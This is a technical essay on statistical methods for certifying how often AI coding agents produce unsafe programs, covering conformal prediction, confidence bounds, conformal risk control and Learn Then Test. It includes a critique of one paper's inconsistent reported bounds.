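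A pass is still some evidence that the unsafe rate is low, since the pass rate falls quickly as the unsafe rate rises. How much it should reassure anyone depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the provider is equally likely to be serving a version with a 2 per cent unsafe rate or one with a 6 per cent rate. A pass makes the 2 per cent version more likely, which lowers the chance that the next program is unsafe from 4 to about 2.8 per cent. If the two versions instead have rates of 6 and 8 per cent, the chance after a pass is about 6.3 per cent. Conformal prediction doesn't use prior beliefs about the unsafe rate, so it can't give the chance that the next program is unsafe after a pass.

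Without independence, the probability that the next program is unsafe, given that the log passes, can be as high as 1. Suppose a batch of 201 programs contains exactly ten unsafe ones. An auditor draws 200 at random as the log, and the remaining program is the next output. The log passes if it contains nine unsafe programs and fails if it contains all ten, so it passes only when the next output is unsafe. This happens with probability 10/201, or 4.98 per cent, so the joint guarantee still holds.

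The same reasoning proves the joint bound for any exchangeable labels. Let T be the total number of unsafe outputs among the n logged ones and the next one. Given T, the next output is equally likely to be any of the n+1 by exchangeability, so it is unsafe with probability T/(n+1). If it is unsafe, the log contains T − 1 unsafe outputs and passes only if T/(n+1) is at most α. The probability of a pass followed by an unsafe output is therefore T/(n+1) if this is at most α, and zero otherwise. This probability is at most α for every T, so its average over T is also at most α.

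The argument also shows why the test can't allow a tenth unsafe program in a log of 200. If the batch of 201 contained 11 unsafe programs, the next program would be unsafe with probability 11/201, or 5.5 per cent. In that case the log would contain the other ten, and a rule that allowed ten would pass it. Zhang and Kang's uncorrected formula allows ten.

### The case for binary scores

The test still has advantages. You only need to count to apply it and check the result. Its guarantee holds exactly at every log size and needs no model of how the labels arise, so it remains valid under some kinds of dependence that would invalidate a standard binomial calculation, such as an unknown model version that affects every output in both months. The safety label also records what the auditor cares about, whereas a graded score such as peak memory may have little to do with safety.

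The joint probability is the right one to use if the company runs the next program without review when the log passes and sends it to a human reviewer when the log fails. It is then the chance that an unsafe program runs unreviewed, and the test keeps that chance to at most 5 per cent, however bad the model is.

But this promise is weak, because a company could make it without using the log, by letting one program in twenty skip review at random. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss a similar rule for prediction sets, which returns every possible answer with probability 1−α and no answer otherwise. This rule has the required coverage but gives no information about the answer. The pass/fail test is better because it usually passes good models and fails bad ones. The 5 per cent guarantee alone does not show this; that requires a calculation like the one in the table, which assumes independent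 outputs.

The company would also probably apply one verdict to a whole month of programs. Each month, the review rule would then let through either all of the unsafe programs or none of them. The 5 per cent limit applies only on average over many logs, so it does not protect a customer in a month when the log passed by luck.

Chance strongly affects the result when the unsafe rate is close to α. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers two analysts who calibrate the same procedure on separate data. If the scores are continuous, their thresholds almost certainly differ, and they will treat some new cases differently. With safety labels, two auditors often get the same threshold, but when they don't, one passes the model and the other fails it. For a model with a 6 per cent unsafe rate and two independent logs of 200, the auditors disagree 36 per cent of the time.

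### Random tie-breaking

In the example with a 6 per cent unsafe rate, the next score exceeds the threshold only 1.4 per cent of the time, although α is 5 per cent. Ties cause most of this gap. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a standard way to remove it, a "smoothed" version of conformal prediction that draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and uses it to weight the tied scores. The probability of an exceedance is then exactly α.

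For safety labels, an unsafe next output ties with all k unsafe outputs in the log, and no score is higher. Its p-value changes from (k+1)/(n+1) to ξ(k+1)/(n+1). The random number ξ can only lower the p-value, so every log that passed before still passes, and some others pass by chance. With 200 programs and α = 0.05, a log with ten unsafe programs passes about 91 per cent of the time. A log with 19, nearly a tenth of the total, passes about half the time.

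With smoothing, a safe output can also count as an exceedance. If the log contains no unsafe programs, a safe next program ties with every entry, so its p-value is ξ and it has a 5 per cent chance of counting as an exceedance.

Random tie-breaking makes the error rate match α, but it adds no information about safety. The labels still record only that k of n outputs were unsafe, and ξ is drawn at random, independently of the model and its programs. Two auditors with identical logs could therefore publish opposite verdicts, and an auditor who disliked the result could be tempted to draw again.

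### Alternatives to a pass or fail

An auditor can get more out of the same labelling work in three ways:

- **Bound the unsafe rate.** If the outputs are independent, the auditor can turn the count k into an upper confidence bound on the unsafe rate, and Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, recommend the exact binomial version whenever losses are only 0 or 1.
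- **Calibrate a graded risk score.** The auditor can use the labels to choose a cut-off on a prediction of how likely each program is to be unsafe, for example with conformal risk control, and send programs above the cut-off for review.
- **Score whole sessions.** When outputs come in conversations or agent runs, the auditor can give each session a score with more than two values, such as how many turns passed before the first violation.

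## What can the log say about the overall rate of unsafe programs?

The conformal test concerns only the next program's label. A customer who will run thousands of programs has more use for the long-run unsafe rate p. The unsafe share of the log, k/n, estimates p, but a log can contain unusually few unsafe programs by chance and make a bad model look good. An auditor can account for this by reporting an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the log that is at least p for all but a fraction δ of the logs they could have drawn. This is a high-probability guarantee, the type Zhang and Kang aim for.

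A log of 200 with nine unsafe programs passes the conformal test at α = 0.05. Its unsafe share is 4.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the overall rate p is about 7.7 per cent, so the log doesn't show that p is at most 5 per cent. A log of 200 would show that with 95 per cent confidence only if it contained at most four unsafe programs.

| Logged outputs | Most unsafe outputs that pass the conformal test, α = 0.05 | Most unsafe outputs that certify p ≤ 5% with 95% confidence |
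|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 |
| 5,000 | 249 | 224 |

The stricter limit of four or fewer unsafe programs in a log of 200 catches more bad models but also fails some good ones. If 6 per cent of a model's outputs are unsafe, it passes the conformal test 23.4 per cent of the time but meets the stricter limit only 0.6 per cent of the time. With an unsafe rate of 2 per cent, a model nearly always passes the conformal test but meets the stricter limit only 63 per cent of the time.

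### Three upper bounds for one log

If the labels are independent and each output is unsafe with probability p, the count k follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which a count of k or lower has probability δ:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to k, equals δ

For nine unsafe programs in 200 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the overall unsafe rate is 7.7 per cent. The bound can fall below the true rate only if the log contains unusually few unsafe programs for that rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

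Zhang and Kang use two other bounds, which apply to any score between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give both in a convenient form. For safety labels, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 200 programs, the second term is 8.7 percentage points whatever the log contains. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V, which for safety labels is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)):

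p ≤ k/n + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

When nearly all the labels are the same, V is small and so is the middle term. For the log with nine unsafe programs, the three terms are 4.5, 4.0 and 4.3 points.

| 95% upper bound on p, log of 200 | No unsafe programs | Nine unsafe programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Exact binomial | 1.5% | 7.7% |

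The exact bound is much lower because it uses the fact that the scores are all 0 or 1. Bates and colleagues recommend the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound instead for graded losses, such as the share of tests a program fails.

Whether Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein gives the tighter bound depends on the log. With 200 entries and δ = 0.05, empirical Bernstein is tighter for up to ten unsafe programs, and Hoeffding is tighter for 11 or more, until the unsafe share becomes very high. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) works out where the tighter bound changes for other values of n and δ.

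The normal approximation taught in introductory statistics gives an upper bound of 6.9 per cent for a log with nine unsafe programs, and an absurd upper bound of zero for a log with none. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, this kind of bound sometimes missed its stated confidence level, especially when the true rate was low.

All these bounds are calculated as if the labels were correct. If the analyser missed 40 per cent of unsafe programs but raised no false alarms, correcting for the misses would raise the 7.7 per cent figure to 12.9 per cent.

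### Where independence comes from

All three bounds require independent labels, but Maurer and Pontil prove the empirical Bernstein bound without requiring the scores to have the same distribution. When the distributions differ, the bound limits the scores' average expected value, which would suit a log that mixes easy and difficult requests.

If an auditor chooses 200 programs at random from the 5,000 that the model wrote last month, the labels in the sample are close to independent, even if many of the 5,000 programs resemble each other. The bound then applies to the share of last month's programs that were unsafe. Applying it to next month also requires assuming that the rate will stay the same.

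Repeated attempts at the same task are a bigger problem because they can make the upper bound too low. Suppose the model attempts each of 40 test tasks five times, and the five attempts always share the same label. If none of the 200 programs is unsafe, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 1.5 per cent. But the log contains only 40 independent results, for which the bound is 7.2 per cent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that certificates become too optimistic when an evaluation runs each task several times. It adds that existing corrections for grouped data certify nothing at realistic numbers of tasks.

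### How many entries do rare failures need?

When the log contains no unsafe outputs, the exact bound simplifies. The probability of n safe outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95 per cent confidence, this is roughly 3/n. To certify an unsafe rate of at most 0.1 per cent, the auditor therefore needs about 3,000 entries, all safe. The conformal test at α = 0.001 needs only 999. Each unsafe output raises the requirement further:

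| Unsafe outputs in the log | Entries to certify p ≤ 5% | Entries to certify p ≤ 1% | Entries to certify p ≤ 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 9,151 |

The auditor has to choose the log size in advance, because someone who keeps adding entries until the count looks good enough will certify too many bad models.

As with the conformal test, a good model can easily fail at the minimum log size. To have a 90 per cent chance of earning the 0.1 per cent certificate with 2,995 entries, a model needs an unsafe rate of no more than about one in 28,000. If the log is larger and the test allows a few unsafe outputs, a single unsafe output is less likely to make a good model fail.

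Bates and colleagues give a more optimistic rule of thumb. For an upper bound within 10 per cent of the true risk, they suggest around 1,000 log entries when the risk is 10 per cent, a few thousand when it is 1 per cent and about 10,000 when it is 0.1 per cent. These numbers are too low for safety labels, which are either 0 or 1 and so vary more than any other scores in that range with the same average. At their confidence level of 90 per cent, a normal approximation gives about 1,500, 16,000 and 160,000 entries instead. Few auditors could label 160,000 programs by hand, so for rare failures they can usually show that the rate is below some limit but not measure it precisely.

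### The changing meaning of "conformal generation risk"

Zhang and Kang's conformal method has almost the same name as "conformal generation risk", an earlier upper confidence bound. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) defined it as a high-probability upper bound on the risk of a language model that retrieves documents before answering. Mintong Kang co-wrote both papers.

*C-RAG* starts from the average risk R̂ on n calibration examples and takes the lower of two bounds:

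min { h⁻¹( ln(1/δ)/n ; R̂ ), Φ⁻¹( δ/e ; n, R̂ ) }

The first bound comes from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, where h measures how far a proposed true risk is from the observed average. The second comes from Bentkus's inequality. Under that inequality, the chance of a low average is at most e (about 2.718) times the corresponding binomial probability. The formula is adapted from Bates and colleagues and works for graded risks, such as how poorly an answer matches a reference text. For nine unsafe programs in 200, the two bounds are 9.0 and 8.6 per cent, and the conformal generation risk is the smaller of them. The exact binomial bound is lower, at 7.7 per cent.

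Zhang and Kang's section on "conformal generation risk certification" instead uses a quantile of the individual risks. For the same log, their formula gives zero, which is a prediction that the next program will be safe. Reading it as an unsafe rate of zero would be a serious mistake.

The notation in *C-RAG* may have contributed to the confusion. *C-RAG* states its guarantee as Pr(R(T(x), y) ≤ α̂) ≥ 1 − δ, where T(x) is the model's output for one input x and y is the reference text. Taken literally, this bounds the risk of a single output, and for safety labels it would often be false. If 20 per cent of programs are unsafe, then with probability 20 per cent the next one has a risk of 1, which exceeds any bound below 1. The formula makes sense only as a bound on average risk. Zhang and Kang's guarantee has the same form but does concern a single output.

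Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, keep the original meaning. Their "conformal safety generation risk" uses the *C-RAG* formula, and the proof relies on the same two inequalities for averages. *C-SafeGen* first appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, before Zhang and Kang's workshop paper, and the preprint followed in October 2026. Its risk score for each output is the probability of unsafe content estimated by a guardrail model, a separate safety classifier. The certificate therefore limits the classifier's average score, and how much that reveals about actual harm depends on the classifier.

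### Zhang and Kang's experiments

Zhang and Kang tested their methods on two agents. They tested Claude Code on the 1,200 HumanEval and MBPP problems and labelled 14.2 per cent of its programs unsafe. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-Agent on web tasks from the WebArena benchmark and labelled 8.9 per cent of the tasks unsafe because the agent leaked sensitive query parameters, visited an unauthorised domain or produced content that violated a policy. For the conformal method, they held out 200 samples for calibration. They set both α and δ to 0.05.

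They also reported coverage, which they define as the proportion of 20 resampled trials in which the true risk was at or below the bound. The table also includes the coding bounds recalculated from the paper's formulas, using 1,200 programs and an unsafe rate of 14.2 per cent.

| Method | Coding bound, reported | Coding bound, recalculated | Coding coverage, reported | Web bound, reported | Web coverage, reported |
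|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.171 | 0.181 | 95.4% | 0.117 | 96.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.157 | 0.181 | 94.9% | 0.104 | 95.0% |
| Conformal | 0.154 | 1 | 95.0% | 0.101 | 95.2% |

A conformal threshold computed from safety labels is either 0 or 1, so it can't be 0.154. At this unsafe rate it would almost certainly be 1, because it would be 0 only if at most ten of the 200 calibration programs were unsafe, which has a probability below one in 10,000. The average threshold over 20 trials couldn't be 0.154 either, because it would be a multiple of 0.05.

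The other two reported bounds don't match their formulas. Zhang and Kang's version of Hoeffding's inequality uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which makes it slightly looser than Maurer and Pontil's. With 1,200 programs, the formula adds 0.039 to the unsafe rate, but the reported bound adds only 0.029, a margin that would require about 2,200 programs. Their empirical Bernstein formula also has larger constants than Maurer and Pontil's, although they cite that paper for it. This formula also adds 0.039, but the reported bound adds only 0.015, which would require about 6,000 programs. Leaving out the 200 calibration programs would make the mismatch worse.

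The exact binomial bound for 170 unsafe programs in 1,200 is about 0.159. The reported empirical Bernstein and conformal bounds are both lower, although the exact bound is the most precise for 0/1 labels. At this sample size, 0.154 would be an upper bound with roughly 87 per cent confidence, not 95.

Some of the coverage figures can't be right under the paper's definition. With 20 trials, the proportion of successful runs must be a multiple of 5 per cent, but Zhang and Kang report figures such as 95.4 and 94.9 per cent. Perhaps they counted something finer, such as batches within each trial, but they don't say so. Even then, the coverage of the Hoeffding bound is surprisingly low. Its margin of 0.029 is almost three standard errors for 1,200 programs, so the bound should succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

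Their claim that the adaptive methods "reduce certified risk by an average of 47%" also needs qualifying. The 47 per cent is the reduction in the gap between the bound and the observed unsafe rate, averaged over empirical Bernstein, conformal and an online method designed for behaviour that changes over time. The bounds are only about 9 per cent lower than Hoeffding's, and that comparison relies on the same doubtful numbers.

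Despite these problems, Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound still hold for independent samples, and conformal prediction still works for exchangeable ones once the formula includes the n+1 correction. The recalculation also doesn't contradict the unsafe rates of 14.2 and 8.9 per cent, which are simple proportions. But the tables are not usable evidence that the conformal method gives tighter bounds on the unsafe rate, and with safety labels the method doesn't bound that rate at all.

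Zhang and Kang also timed the calculations on 1,000 samples. The conformal method took 0.091 seconds and Hoeffding took 0.018. Labelling takes so much longer than either calculation that an auditor can ignore the difference.

### Bounds for the next batch

A certificate often covers a fixed period in which the model will write m programs, and the customer may care how many of them will be unsafe. A bound on p doesn't directly limit that number, because a batch can contain too many unsafe programs by chance even if the long-run rate is acceptable.

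*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) derives limits for such batches. If p were known, the number of unsafe programs in the batch would follow a binomial distribution. Since the auditor has only an estimate of p, Zwart uses a beta-binomial distribution, which is wider because it also includes the uncertainty from the log.

A counting argument that assumes only exchangeability gives an upper limit on the number of unsafe programs in the next batch. Suppose k of the n programs in the log are unsafe, and y of the m programs in the next batch are. Under exchangeability, every set of n programs from the combined n + m was equally likely to become the log, so we can calculate the chance that the log would contain k or fewer of the k + y unsafe programs. If that chance is at most δ, we rule out y. The limit is the largest y that remains, and the batch exceeds it with probability at most δ, averaged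 over both logs and batches.

For a log of 200 with nine unsafe programs and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Programs in the next batch | Upper limit on unsafe programs | Limit as a share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |

The first row is the conformal test. For a batch of one, the rule excludes an unsafe program exactly when (k+1)/(n+1) is at most δ. For very large batches, the limit, as a share of the batch, approaches the exact binomial bound of 7.7 per cent. The pass/fail test and the confidence bound are therefore the same method applied at opposite extremes of batch size, which is why their results differ.

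A single program is very likely to be safe at any unsafe rate that is plausible given this log, so the zero in the first row is less reassuring than it looks. A company that expects to run 1,000 programs should use the last row and plan for as many as 80 unsafe ones.

Zwart describes the beta-binomial limits as exact under exchangeability. But the formula in the paper's appendix adds 1 or 1/2 to the counts of both safe and unsafe outcomes, which acts like a weak prior belief about p. The counting argument doesn't require this addition. The two approaches give similar limits unless the log is very short.

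### A separate sample for the audit

Zwart's main proposal, calibrate-and-audit, is for systems that use a threshold to decide what to do with each output. Developers set the threshold on one labelled sample and then measure the system's performance on another. Reusing the first sample can give misleading results. In the earlier example with 99 memory peaks and no ties, exactly four logged programs exceed the threshold however good the model is, so counting them gives no information about how often future programs will exceed it.

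Suppose the company sends programs with a high risk score to a human reviewer and runs the rest immediately. To estimate how many unsafe programs will run without review, it sets the cut-off using the first sample, then draws a fresh sample of 200 programs. Three of them are unsafe and below the cut-off, a rate of 1.5 per cent. By the counting argument, the 95 per cent upper limit on unsafe programs run without review is 40 in the next 1,000 programs. The company can also use the second sample to estimate how many programs reviewers will receive.

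An auditor who only wants the overall unsafe rate needs only one sample, because the labels aren't used to set a threshold. A second sample is needed if someone uses the first to choose a threshold, a prompt or a model version.

Zwart also adjusts the conformal threshold itself for a finite batch. In simulations with 100 calibration scores, the target was for at least 90 per cent of the next 100 scores to stay within the threshold. The ordinary conformal threshold missed this target in 41 per cent of the simulated cases. Zwart then used the beta-binomial distribution to choose a stricter threshold that would miss the target at most 10 per cent of the time. It missed in 9.6 per cent of the simulated cases.

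If there are too few labels to split into two samples, Zwart suggests a leave-one-out calculation. It removes one entry, recomputes the threshold from the others, records what the system would have done with the removed entry, and repeats this for every entry. In simulations with 500 entries per sample, the resulting intervals were close to those from a separate audit sample. But the recomputed thresholds are based on mostly the same data, so the outcomes are not independent, and Zwart recommends the method for planning but not for certification.

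## How can 0/1 outcomes set the cut-off on a graded risk score?

A company that reviews only its riskier programs can identify them by giving each program a risk score before running it. The score is a prediction between 0 and 1 of how likely the program is to be unsafe. The company can then accept every program that scores below a cut-off λ and refuse the others, either by blocking them or by sending them to a reviewer. The auditor can use the safety labels in the log to choose λ. Each label is only 0 or 1, but the scores are graded, so the cut-off can fall anywhere in their range.

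The score could come from an analyser's warnings, a language model's judgement or the coding model's own confidence. As with any conformal method, the developers have to set the scoring formula before anyone looks at the labels. The log also has to include labels for both high-scoring and low-scoring programs, and a company that labels only the programs it accepted won't have labels for the high-scoring ones.

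### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction from the probability of an error to the expected value of a loss. For the audit, their method has four steps:

1. At each possible cut-off λ, give a logged program a loss of 1 if it is unsafe and scores below λ, and a loss of 0 otherwise.
2. Add up the losses. The total A(λ) is the number of unsafe programs that the company would have accepted at that cut-off.
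3. Choose the largest λ for which (A(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. If there is none, refuse everything.
4. Accept new programs that score below λ.

With 500 programs and α = 0.02, α(n+1) is 10.02, so the company can accept at most nine of the log's unsafe programs. The auditor sorts the unsafe programs by risk score from lowest to highest and sets λ to the tenth score. If the log has fewer than ten unsafe programs, the company can accept everything.

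The next program is then both accepted and unsafe with probability at most α. It can be unsafe and below the cut-off only if it is among the ten lowest-scoring unsafe programs when pooled with the 500 logged ones. Because the programs are exchangeable, it is equally likely to be any of the 501, so the probability is at most 10/501, or just under 2 per cent.

The general proof is similar. The added 1 is the worst loss the next program could have. The proof also requires that the losses never rise when the cut-off becomes stricter, which holds here because lowering λ can only remove programs from the accepted group.

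For 0/1 losses, this is split conformal prediction with a different calibration score. The calibration score is minus the risk score for an unsafe program and minus infinity for a safe one, so the highest calibration scores belong to the unsafe programs with the lowest risk scores. The conformal threshold is the 491st smallest of these 500 calibration scores, and reversing its sign gives the cut-off. If every program had the same risk score, the company could only accept all of them or none, and the method would reduce to the pass/fail test.

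A graded score brings the rate of accepted unsafe programs much closer to the tolerance α. In the earlier example of a model with a 6 per cent unsafe rate, the pass/fail test at α = 0.05 let through an unsafe program only 1.4 per cent of the time. With a graded score, a log of 500 and α = 0.02, the threshold lets through an unsafe program from the same model almost exactly 2 per cent of the time.

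This guarantee still holds only on average across logs. If the programs are independent and no scores tie, the long-run rate of accepted unsafe programs varies from log to log with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and it exceeds 2 per cent for about 46 per cent of logs. For a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05, the auditor can allow four accepted unsafe programs in the log instead of nine. The long-run rate then exceeds 2 per cent for about 3 per cent of logs.

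The method also needs scores that separate the programs finely enough. Suppose the score is the number of analyser warnings, and 400 of the 500 programs have none. If 15 of those 400 are unsafe, the tenth unsafe program has a score of zero, and the company has to refuse every program.

Losses can be graded too. An auditor could assign a loss of 0.1 to a crash and 1 to a leaked password, and the total loss in the log could then be at most 9.02. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels a model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

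### The unsafe share among accepted programs

Suppose the log of 500 programs contains 30 unsafe ones, and the auditor sorts all 500 from lowest to highest risk score. The table shows what happens as the cut-off rises. A test described below uses the last column.

| Programs accepted | Unsafe programs accepted | (Unsafe accepted + 1)/501 | Unsafe share of accepted programs | p-value for a 5% limit on that share |
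|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 3 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 5 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 9 | 2.0% | 2.25% | 0.4% |
| 450 | 17 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| 500 | 30 | 6.2% | 6.0% | 87% |

If the 401st of the 500 programs is the tenth unsafe one, conformal risk control at α = 0.02 accepts the first 400. Nine of these are unsafe, which is 1.8 per cent of all programs but 2.25 per cent of the accepted ones. The guarantee limits the first rate, which equals the second multiplied by the share of programs accepted.

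The two rates are close here because the company accepts most programs. With a worse risk score, the tenth unsafe program might have ranked 101st. The company would then have accepted 100 programs, nine of them unsafe. Conformal risk control would have given the same 2 per cent guarantee, but the unsafe share of accepted programs would have been 9 per cent.

A server operator may care mainly about the total number of unsafe programs that run on the server, and conformal risk control limits that number as a share of all the programs the model writes. A customer who receives only the accepted programs has more reason to care about what share of those programs is unsafe.

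That share is harder to control because it can fall as the cut-off rises, so a stricter cut-off is not always safer by this measure. In the table, the one unsafe program among the first 20 makes up 5 per cent of them, but only 1 per cent of the first 100.

The proof of conformal risk control doesn't allow some programs' losses to fall while others' rise as the cut-off increases. This rules out one way to express the unsafe share of accepted programs as a loss, which assigns 1 to an accepted unsafe program, 0 to an accepted safe program, and α to a refused program. The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the unsafe share of accepted programs is at most α. But when a rising cut-off reaches a safe program, that program's loss falls from α to 0, and when it reaches an unsafe program, the loss rises from α to 1.

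Angelopoulos and colleagues propose a repair that replaces each loss with the highest loss the same program would have at any stricter cut-off. This doesn't work here because every safe program would still have a loss of α after being accepted. The average loss could then never fall below α, and the added 1 would push it above α, so the method would refuse everything.

Ignoring the problem can push the expected loss above the promised limit. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse an artificial example in which the losses at different cut-offs are independent. Suppose 100 cut-offs each have a true risk of 10 per cent, and refusing everything has no risk. With a log of 100 and α = 0.05, the chance that at least one bad cut-off looks acceptable is about 91 per cent. The expected loss is therefore 9.1 per cent instead of the promised 5.

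They also prove an upper limit on the excess, which grows in proportion to √(log m / n) for m cut-offs and n log entries. With 100 cut-offs and 500 entries, the limit is 8 percentage points, which is of little use to an auditor who wants to keep the rate below 2 per cent. Reducing the limit to 2 points would take roughly 8,000 entries. The real excess is probably much smaller than the limit, since neighbouring cut-offs accept nearly the same programs.

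### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the requirement that losses move in one direction by treating each cut-off as a separate hypothesis to test. One of their applications is a classifier that may decline to answer, which is mathematically the same as a company that may refuse a program. The auditor's version works like this:

1. Before looking at the labels, list the candidate cut-offs and the order in which to test them.
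2. At each cut-off, count the accepted programs N and the unsafe ones among them, A.
3. Calculate the probability that a binomial variable with N trials and success probability α is A or lower. This is the p-value.
4. Certify each cut-off whose p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first one that fails.

If the true unsafe share at a cut-off is above α, the probability of getting a p-value of δ or less is at most δ. The p-value comes from the same binomial calculation as the exact bound on the overall unsafe rate, but uses only the accepted programs.

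In the table, the auditor might start with the cut-off that accepts 100 programs and work downwards. With α and δ both 0.05, the cut-offs that accept 100, 200, 300 and 400 programs all pass, and the one that accepts 450 fails. The company can choose any of these four, even after seeing the results, and would probably choose the one that accepts 400. It can then state with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of the programs it accepts in the long run will be unsafe.

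Testing several cut-offs usually requires a correction, because each test is another chance to make a mistake, but the fixed order makes the correction unnecessary. The auditor can certify a bad cut-off only if the earliest bad one in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

The Bonferroni correction, a simpler alternative, divides δ by the number of cut-offs. With the seven cut-offs in the table, it would require a p-value below 0.7 per cent and would still certify the one that accepts 400. With 1,000 cut-offs, it would require a p-value below 0.005 per cent, and no cut-off in the table would pass.

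The order in which the auditor tests the cut-offs matters, however. If the auditor had started with the cut-off that accepts only 20 programs, the first p-value would have been 74 per cent and the procedure would have certified nothing. At α = δ = 0.05, a cut-off must accept at least 59 programs to pass, even if they are all safe. The auditor can use an older set of risk scores to choose a starting cut-off that will accept enough programs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ divided between them.

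With this log, none of the cut-offs in the table would pass Learn Then Test at a limit of 2 per cent on the unsafe share, although conformal risk control at α = 0.02 accepts 400 programs. Learn Then Test is stricter because it limits a different rate and gives a high-probability guarantee. It also assumes that the programs are drawn independently from one distribution, whereas conformal risk control needs only exchangeability.

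Learn Then Test can also control several risks at once. If the auditor records crashes and vulnerabilities separately, each can have its own limit. A cut-off's p-value is then the larger of the p-values for the two risks, so it passes only if it meets both limits.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) provides an average guarantee on accepted outputs. It selects the cases with confident predictions, then builds prediction sets for them using conformal risk control. One of its two algorithms computes the thresholds from the calibration and new cases together, which keeps the cases exchangeable.

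### The least a company must refuse

If a model's unsafe rate is above α, the company has to refuse some programs to bring the unsafe share of accepted ones down to α. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* derives the smallest share of programs the company must refuse.

Let μ be the unsafe rate before any refusals and a the share of programs that the company accepts. Accepted unsafe programs can make up at most αa of the total. Refused unsafe programs can make up at most 1 − a, which happens if every refused program is unsafe. Therefore

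μ ≤ αa + (1 − a)

and rearranging gives

share refused = 1 − a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

At the 14.2 per cent unsafe rate that Zhang and Kang measured and α = 5 per cent, the company would have to refuse at least 0.092/0.95, or about 9.7 per cent, of all programs. Of 1,000 programs, 142 are unsafe. If the company refuses 97 of these and nothing else, it accepts 903 programs, of which 45, or just under 5 per cent, are unsafe. Conformal risk control instead limits accepted unsafe programs to 5 per cent of all programs, which would require refusing at least 92.

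Neither a different statistical method nor a larger log can reduce this minimum. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* therefore recommends estimating μ before calibrating. In its experiments on open-domain questions, five models had an average error rate of 80.4 per cent, so a limit of 10 per cent would have required them to withhold at least 78 per cent of their answers.

Certification also needs a margin for chance. Even if the risk score ranked all 142 unsafe programs in a log of 1,000 above every safe one, the company would have to refuse about 109 programs, instead of 97, to certify a 5 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence.

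Real risk scores are much worse than that. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 21 per cent of the insecure programs when set to flag 12 per cent of the secure ones. If it did equally well on these 1,000 programs, it would flag about 30 unsafe and 103 safe ones. Refusing all 133 would reduce the unsafe share only from 14.2 to 12.9 per cent. Even allowing for flaws in that comparison's tests, the company would probably need a far better score to cut that share to 5 per cent without refusing a large fraction of its safe programs.

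Combining several scores may not help much. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* fitted a weighted combination on separate data, which preserves the guarantee, but it ranked outputs only slightly better and led to no more certified cut-offs. Across 716 settings, each pairing a model and dataset with a score and target, the most powerful of three tests certified a cut-off in only 80 cases at strict targets. The tasks were text extraction, question answering and classification, so the figures for code could differ.

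### Studies of generated code

Researchers have applied these methods to code generation, but mostly to control correctness rather than security. *Selective Code Generation under Correctness and Security Risk*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, addresses both with a method called joint-CRC. The method counts a program as bad if it fails a test or a static analyser flags it, and uses conformal risk control to limit how often the system accepts a bad program.

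For each task, joint-CRC generates eight programs with a model and groups them by whether they pass the tests and whether the analyser finds anything. The system accepts if the largest group of good programs is big enough, and it uses the log to set the required size.

The experiment used 13 prompts, each for a single function and based on an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Two models wrote the programs. The method accepted correct and clean code in 82.6 per cent of cases and accepted no bad code. Accepting the model's first program unchecked let through bad code in 42 per cent of cases, and adding a Semgrep check reduced this to 26 per cent. Conformal risk control for security alone let through no programs with security warnings, but it still let through code that failed tests in 34 per cent of cases.

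Thirteen prompts are too few to support a strict target. Even if all 13 were used for calibration, α could not be lower than 1/14, or 7.1 per cent, and none would be left for testing. With six for calibration, the minimum would be 14 per cent. The absence of failures is also weak evidence, because the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after 13 independent successes is about 21 per cent. Using two models and eight programs per task produces more results but no new prompts.

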